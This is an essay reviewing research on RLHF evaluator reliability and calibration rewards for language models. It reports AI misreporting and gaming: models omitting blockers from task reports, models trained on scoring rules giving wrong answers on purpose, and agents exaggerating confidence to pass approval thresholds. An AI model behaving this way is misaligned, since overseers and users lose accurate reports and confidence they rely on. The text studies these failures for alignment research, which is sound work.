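Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and designed their simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that these users were gullible, although the effect persisted when those hints were removed. The experiments therefore show the effects of training on such feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it.

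Current models can also leave out bad news about their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

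This resembles the failed bookings, but it does not show that training for approval was the cause. A reward for finishing tasks or some other part of training could have the same effect. To find out, OpenAI would need a control like Wen and colleagues', with the same model trained on a reward that doesn't depend on how its work looks to people.

### Evaluators who change their minds

An evaluator's preferences can depend on how much they trust the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, training on that preference may send it off the cliff.

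They tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but went faster in one than the other. People who had seen the crash chose the slower clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

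The effect was small, each group had only 46 people, and neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Still, the result suggests that trust can affect the reward before training starts. A developer who showed evaluators only the car's best drives would get a reward model that favoured bolder driving.

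Some preferences may hardly exist until someone asks about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. In four of the 20 comparisons, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps.

That figure understates how much people knew. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had chosen, so they seem to have remembered their choice but not objected to the swap. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. The swap also came after people chose, when ordinary RLHF would already have recorded their actual choice. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more worrying for RLHF.

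In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

These are extreme cases. In a dataset of harm ratings, people scored paired requests with the same meaning within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. That comparison covers only three pairs of requests.

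Random inconsistency does less damage than a bias. If 10% of choices flip at random, an answer that 75% of people prefer will still win 70% of the time, so the reward is weaker but still favors the same answer. Enough flips can still do harm. Wu trained reward models on a dataset of human preferences after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers in a small reward model, while halving the gap in a larger model took 33%.

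Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. As more labels were reversed, the scores also tended to depend more on an answer's length. When evaluators supply less information about quality, surface features can have more influence on the scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in the harm ratings isn't random. Less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't obviously better, because someone who gives nearly every dangerous request 100 will look very consistent when their scores have no room to vary. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

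### How far approval tracks quality

Defenders of RLHF can point out that people mostly prefer good answers for good reasons. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with true correctness and 0.63 with another person's verdicts, so correctness was not much worse than a second evaluator's verdict at predicting the first's. Shapira and colleagues' results also favour RLHF on most questions, since corrections scored at least as well as agreement on 60–70% of them. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

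A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in verdicts unexplained, and training exploits this unexplained variation, an example of Goodhart's law. After the model was trained on the two simple tests, evaluators were wrong about 45.7% of programs, so their verdicts were a much worse guide to correctness than before.

Better-informed evaluators should narrow the gap, and Wen and colleagues' control is some evidence that they do. The "true" answers to the questions came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. People with no time limit also wrote the full test sets for the programs, which averaged 34 tests each. The control in effect rewarded the model for satisfying careful people instead of hurried ones. Correctness rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the other runs.

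Giving people more time to judge isn't enough by itself. The people whose judgements of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. This may be because those people were judging arguments written to persuade, because the reward model copied their judgements imperfectly, or both. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

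In simulation, training also usually works best when evaluators know what the system can do. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, using preferences from simulated evaluators. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with evaluators who knew this and −8.45 with evaluators who assumed it would never slip. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, it did better with the evaluators who wrongly assumed perfect control, with a return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

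Replacing people with AI judges brings other problems. Wu told fifteen AI models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of the models almost always objected, since their earlier choice was still in the conversation. But when the user said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

Developers can also give human evaluators AI-written critiques, or have two models debate an answer in front of them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. If developers can check at least some answers independently, they can also have the model state how likely each answer is to be right and reward it for accurate probabilities.

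## Rewards that compare trust with measured reliability

A policy rewarded for trust has no reason to stop once people trust it more than they should. The direct remedy is to reward a match between trust and actual reliability. If $T$ is the trust estimate and $r$ is actual reliability, the designer subtracts

$$\lambda\,(T - r)^2$$

from the reward. Too much trust then costs as much as too little. Shaping towards a fixed level of trust is similar, but here the target moves with the policy's reliability.

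### Closing the gap by getting worse

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time and people's trust in it is 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.09. The robot can remove the penalty by raising people's trust to 0.9 or by failing more often until its reliability drops to 0.6. Trust usually changes slowly, so failing more often may be quicker.

In the Beta model with the earlier weights of 10 and 20, trust settles at $r/(2-r)$, where $r$ is the robot's success rate. The gap between reliability and trust is widest when the robot succeeds about 59% of the time, so a robot that starts below that point can narrow the gap by getting worse. If it always fails, trust and reliability are both zero, and trust is perfectly calibrated.

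Adding a task reward to the penalty can prevent this. Suppose the task reward is $r$ and trust stays at 0.6 for now. With $\lambda = 1$, the total reward is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.6 at a reliability of 0.6, so the robot does better by staying reliable. With $\lambda = 5$, the totals are 0.45 and 0.6, so it does better by failing more often. Small drops in reliability from 0.9 start to raise the total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or less, lowering reliability never raises the total at any fixed level of trust, because the gap between trust and reliability can't be larger than 1.

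The designer also needs a measure of reliability that the policy can't influence. Take the robot that succeeds in 80 of 100 cases, including 48 of the 50 that people check. If trust is 0.96 and the designer measures reliability from those 50 cases, the penalty is zero. The designer has to choose which cases to check at random and keep the mix of tasks fixed, or the robot could improve its record by choosing easy ones.

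With random checks, the designer doesn't even have to estimate reliability first. Let $y$ be 1 if a checked case was a success and 0 if it was a failure. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-y)^2\big] = (T-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The second term doesn't depend on trust, so the penalty is still smallest when trust equals reliability. This squared difference between a probability and an outcome is the *Brier score*, the best-known *proper scoring rule*. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to someone who states the true probability. A robot that always fails and that nobody trusts also gets a perfect score, so the task reward is still necessary.

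A robot can influence trust only indirectly, but a language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, and the designer can score that statement without estimating anyone's trust.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models this way. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

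$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

For any chance $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this formula. First, whatever the answer, the reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. Second, when $q = p$ the reward is $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right, and a policy can no longer increase its reward by giving worse answers to look calibrated.

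The theorem requires a bounded scoring rule and a reliable way to check whether each answer is right, which is why the experiments use questions with known answers. The second part of the theorem doesn't hold for the logarithmic score, which is proper but can fall without limit. The theorem identifies which responses receive the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them, or that the model can tell a question it has a 60% chance of answering correctly from one where the chance is 90%.

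Adding a reward for being believed would undo the first part. Suppose listeners accept an answer with probability equal to the stated confidence, and the designer adds $w$ points for each acceptance. The model then scores best by stating a confidence of $p + w/2$. At $w = 0.8$, the model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming certainty. If acceptance is the only reward, as it roughly is in training on human approval, the model does best by claiming certainty however likely its answer is to be wrong.

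Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
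|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, a model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, as it would be if the model always claimed complete certainty. RLCR removed nearly all of this error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%, compared with training on correctness alone.

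Most of the gain comes from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty only lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model that said "62%" after every answer on HotpotQA would have almost no calibration error, but its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.24. The correctness-trained model scored 0.37 and RLCR scored 0.21, so most of the improvement is in the average level of confidence. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, RLCR gives the right one more confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

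Confidence in a single answer also doesn't show how likely each alternative is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The model might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On a set of medical cases, its three diagnoses included 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate tries by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model, which matters if people read only the first diagnosis.

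### When calibration rewards teach wrong answers

Earlier methods trained models on a scoring rule alone. Damani and colleagues warned that a model could then give wrong answers on purpose and state zero confidence in them, much like the robot that always fails. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained three small models with many different rewards. The results below are for the smallest Qwen model (three billion parameters) on another version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. A deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below the value in the second column.

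| Reward | Wrong on purpose pays below | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier score (as in RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Doubling the weight on calibration reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The larger drop on hard questions fits the theory, since the model's chance of being right is more often below 50% there. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user might find that honest, but these models could have answered some of those questions correctly.

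The severity of the flaw depends on the data. With the doubled Brier score, accuracy hardly changed on one mathematics dataset but fell to almost zero on another, so a designer who tested only on the first would think the reward was safe.

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards avoid the flaw, among those that depend on the model's stated confidence and whether its answer is right. The average reward must be highest when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right, and a model that states its confidence honestly must earn more as that chance rises. Many rewards meet both conditions, including some that are more lenient towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. The trained models mostly leaned towards the error their reward treated more leniently.

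A reward can meet all the conditions and still train a policy badly. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores meets them, but training with it cut accuracy on easy questions in the harder mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%. The best policy under this reward would not have lost that accuracy, so the training must have failed to find it.

Tan and colleagues also show that RLCR's reward equals an average score on a quiz, building on one by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 0.7, a wrong answer loses 2.33 points. Suppose the threshold varies at random, with low thresholds more common than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$), and the model's answer counts whenever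 its stated confidence is above the threshold. The average score is then exactly RLCR's reward. In effect, RLCR trains a model to serve people with different standards of caution, each of whom acts on an answer only if the stated confidence meets theirs.

### Training against a listener

Real listeners also respond to tone and detail. A model could state 60% confidence and then describe its answer so vividly that listeners believe it anyway. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore scores how a listener acts on the whole response.

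Their listener is a second language model. It reads the response with the actual answer blanked out, so that it has to go by how confident the response sounds, and gives a probability of accepting it. The researchers rank the four possible outcomes:

- *Best, and equally good:* a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that the listener rejects.
- *Worse:* a right answer that the listener rejects.
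- *Worst:* a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

They collected ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, paired better outcomes with worse ones, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. This method, direct preference optimisation, learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of by trial and error.

The researchers then showed five people answers to 100 questions, from before and after training, and asked them to accept or reject each answer. They left out questions whose answers people already knew. The number of wrong answers accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. Based on these counts, people accepted about 76% of the wrong answers before training and about 41% after. The effect is large, but five people is a very small sample.

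Some of the improvement probably comes from the model declining to answer, since "I don't know" is easy to reject. In the larger automatic test, the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 0.8% to 25%. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. On a separate test of common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

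The ranking has the same weakness as the gap penalty, because a wrong answer that convinces nobody counts as much as a right answer that convinces. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this weakness, since its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. Training on a fixed set of its own earlier responses may have limited its chances to do so. A version of LACIE that learned by trial and error would need an extra reward for correct answers.

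### Matching confidence to the model's own doubts

The two methods so far work only when the correct answers are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares a model's stated confidence with the consistency of its answers. If the model gives the same answer in seven out of ten tries, its stated confidence should be about 0.7.

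The model also predicts what share of the sentences in its response carry a confidence close to their measured consistency. If it predicts 60% and the actual share is 80%, its self-judgement scores $1 - (0.6-0.8)^2 = 0.96$. When this score is high, training more strongly reinforces responses that already match confidence to consistency better than average. The reward also includes smaller terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

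On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated confidence and consistency, averaged over ten datasets, the results for two models with eight billion parameters were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Without the self-judgement step, the same reward left Qwen3 slightly worse than before training. With that step, the reward worked on all ten datasets, although the training questions came from only one.

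By this standard, however, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten should state complete confidence in it. For Llama, consistency predicted accuracy better after ordinary reinforcement learning (a Brier score of 0.20) than with metacognitive feedback (0.26). Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, so this method is most useful where more consistent answers are also more accurate.

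A separate model then turns the numbers into phrases such as "probably". Human raters judged how natural and helpful the wording was, and they preferred it to an earlier method's wording about 96% of the time. Nobody measured whether they relied on the right answers.

### When approval depends on stated confidence

A system that acts on its own may have to state its confidence before it gets permission. A coding agent might have to be 70% sure of a change before it can make it without asking. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent can't have three properties at once:

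- *Helpfulness:* it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- *Calibration:* its stated confidence is the true chance of success in every single case.
- *Autonomy:* it always gets approval.

To prove this, suppose the best available change has a 60% chance of working. A helpful agent chooses that change and a calibrated agent reports 60%, but the supervisor's rule then blocks the change. The agent can therefore keep any two of the properties but not all three. It can ask permission, overstate the chance as 70%, or make a smaller, less helpful change that is more likely to work.

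Put this way, the impossibility is close to a description of what an approval threshold is for. A supervisor who sets one wants the agent to lose some autonomy. The more informative result is about incentives. Suppose the agent's reward is a Brier score with weight $w_C$, plus a task reward $R$ with weight $w_A$ that it gets only if the supervisor approves. If its true chance of success $p$ is below the threshold $r_{\min}$, exaggerating pays whenever

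$$w_A R > w_C\,(r_{\min} - p)^2$$

For the agent with a 60% chance, the right-hand side is only 0.01 times $w_C$. The Brier score penalizes a small exaggeration only slightly, so even a tiny reward for approval is enough to encourage one. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. By the bound in the paper, about 600 observed outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

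The supervisor can allow for this by raising the threshold. Suppose they want to approve only actions with at least a 70% chance, every action has the same $R$, and $w_A R / w_C$ is 0.04. If the threshold is 0.9, agents with a true chance between 70% and 90% gain by claiming 90%, and agents below 70% don't. The supervisor then approves exactly the right actions, even though some of the claims are false. If the ratio is above 0.09, no threshold works.

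### Do the assumptions fit real training?

The theorem realistically assumes that some tasks fall below the threshold, but its definition of calibration is much stricter than the usual one. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 55% chance on the other half, and it reports a 75% chance every time. Its calibration error is zero and its estimate clears a 70% threshold on every task, so by the usual measure it has all three properties. Lovén and colleagues exclude this case because such estimates are useless for deciding which actions to approve, but a company that audits only average calibration could miss it.

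The incentive to exaggerate depends on what training rewards. RLCR as Damani and colleagues use it has no approval step, so a model gains nothing by clearing a threshold. A small change would create the incentive. If a designer added an approval threshold of 70%, gave the point for correctness only to approved answers, and still scored every confidence, raising a lower confidence to 70% would increase the expected reward whenever the true chance of being right was above about 23%. Anyone who trains an agent in a setting where blocked actions receive no reward could create this problem without noticing.

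Lovén and colleagues also assume that the task reward lies between 0 and 1, so approval never lowers the agent's reward, even for actions that will probably fail. Kalai and colleagues' quiz suggests a way to change that. If an approved success earns 1 point and an approved failure loses 2.33, an agent with less than a 70% chance of success loses points on average when it gets approval. Agents would still have to ask about uncertain tasks, but reporting their confidence honestly would be the best policy on both sides of the threshold. The designer has to know the threshold in advance and be able to detect failures, including those the agent has an incentive to hide.

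The paper's experiment provides little evidence about training. Lovén and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming and collected up to 32 responses to each. They then selected the response with the highest score, calculated as the Brier score plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The 540 configurations combine six response counts, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

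All five predictions held, both in the original test and with two other models. With 32 responses and the largest bonus, the Brier score of the chosen responses was 41% worse than without a bonus. On tasks where the model's chance of success was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the chosen responses had a confidence just above the threshold, compared with 19% when there was only one response. Without a bonus, choosing from 32 responses instead of one halved the Brier score.

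But the results only confirm the reward's arithmetic, since a formula that gives points for clearing the threshold will pick responses that clear it. The experiment did not change the model, and the researchers list training by reinforcement learning as untested, so it is unknown whether, or how quickly, a trained model would learn to exploit the reward. In an early attempt to use the model's stated confidence, 93% of the chosen responses claimed 100% and the rest 95%, so the researchers instead calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

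The paper proposes two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. Under *commitment*, the agent hands every task below the threshold to a trusted person or a stronger system, and something outside the agent enforces this. Under *role separation*, a second model that gains nothing from approval reports the confidence. This critic needs as much information about the agent's chances of success as the agent has. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that it can come close on familiar tasks, since their separate confidence judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On other datasets the error was 0.24, which would let through many actions that the supervisor meant to stop.

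### What people do with a stated confidence

Calibrated statements produce calibrated trust only if people read them correctly and act accordingly. Suppose someone loses 1 point by checking an answer and 5 points by relying on a wrong one. They should check whenever the chance of error is above 20%. If a model outputs "I think it's Tarawa" and such answers are right 60% of the time, someone who relies on them loses 2 points on average, twice as much as by checking. A reader who takes "I think" as politeness will rely on the answer anyway, and improving the model's calibration won't help.

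*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted their reliance according to apparent confidence, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a large study in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", reduced overreliance.

How much a hedge affects people's reliance on an AI depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". For each question, people chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The same people were more likely to rely on the AI after a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is common, than after its English translation.

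The researchers also had three models from 2024 answer exam questions and express a level of confidence. The best of them, GPT-4o, hedged more in Japanese. This should have protected Japanese readers, but their habit of discounting hedges cancelled it out. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. People also tend to rely on plain answers, which express no level of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. If a model hedges only when asked to, its answers will therefore seem more certain than they are.

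To fix this, calibration would have to account for how readers respond to the wording. Liu and colleagues' method already separates the confidence number from the wording, so a designer could choose phrases for each language based on how its speakers act on them. LACIE could go further by training with a listener that discounts hedges as much as Japanese readers do, which should teach the model to express doubt more strongly.

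Both ideas need data on what people believe and what they do, which could be collected with the study design in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). Participants read an AI's moves in a shared puzzle and judge separately how likely each move is to be correct, how confident the AI seems and what they would do next. If people misjudge the AI's confidence, the designer can change the wording, but that may not be enough if they judge it correctly and still follow bad advice.
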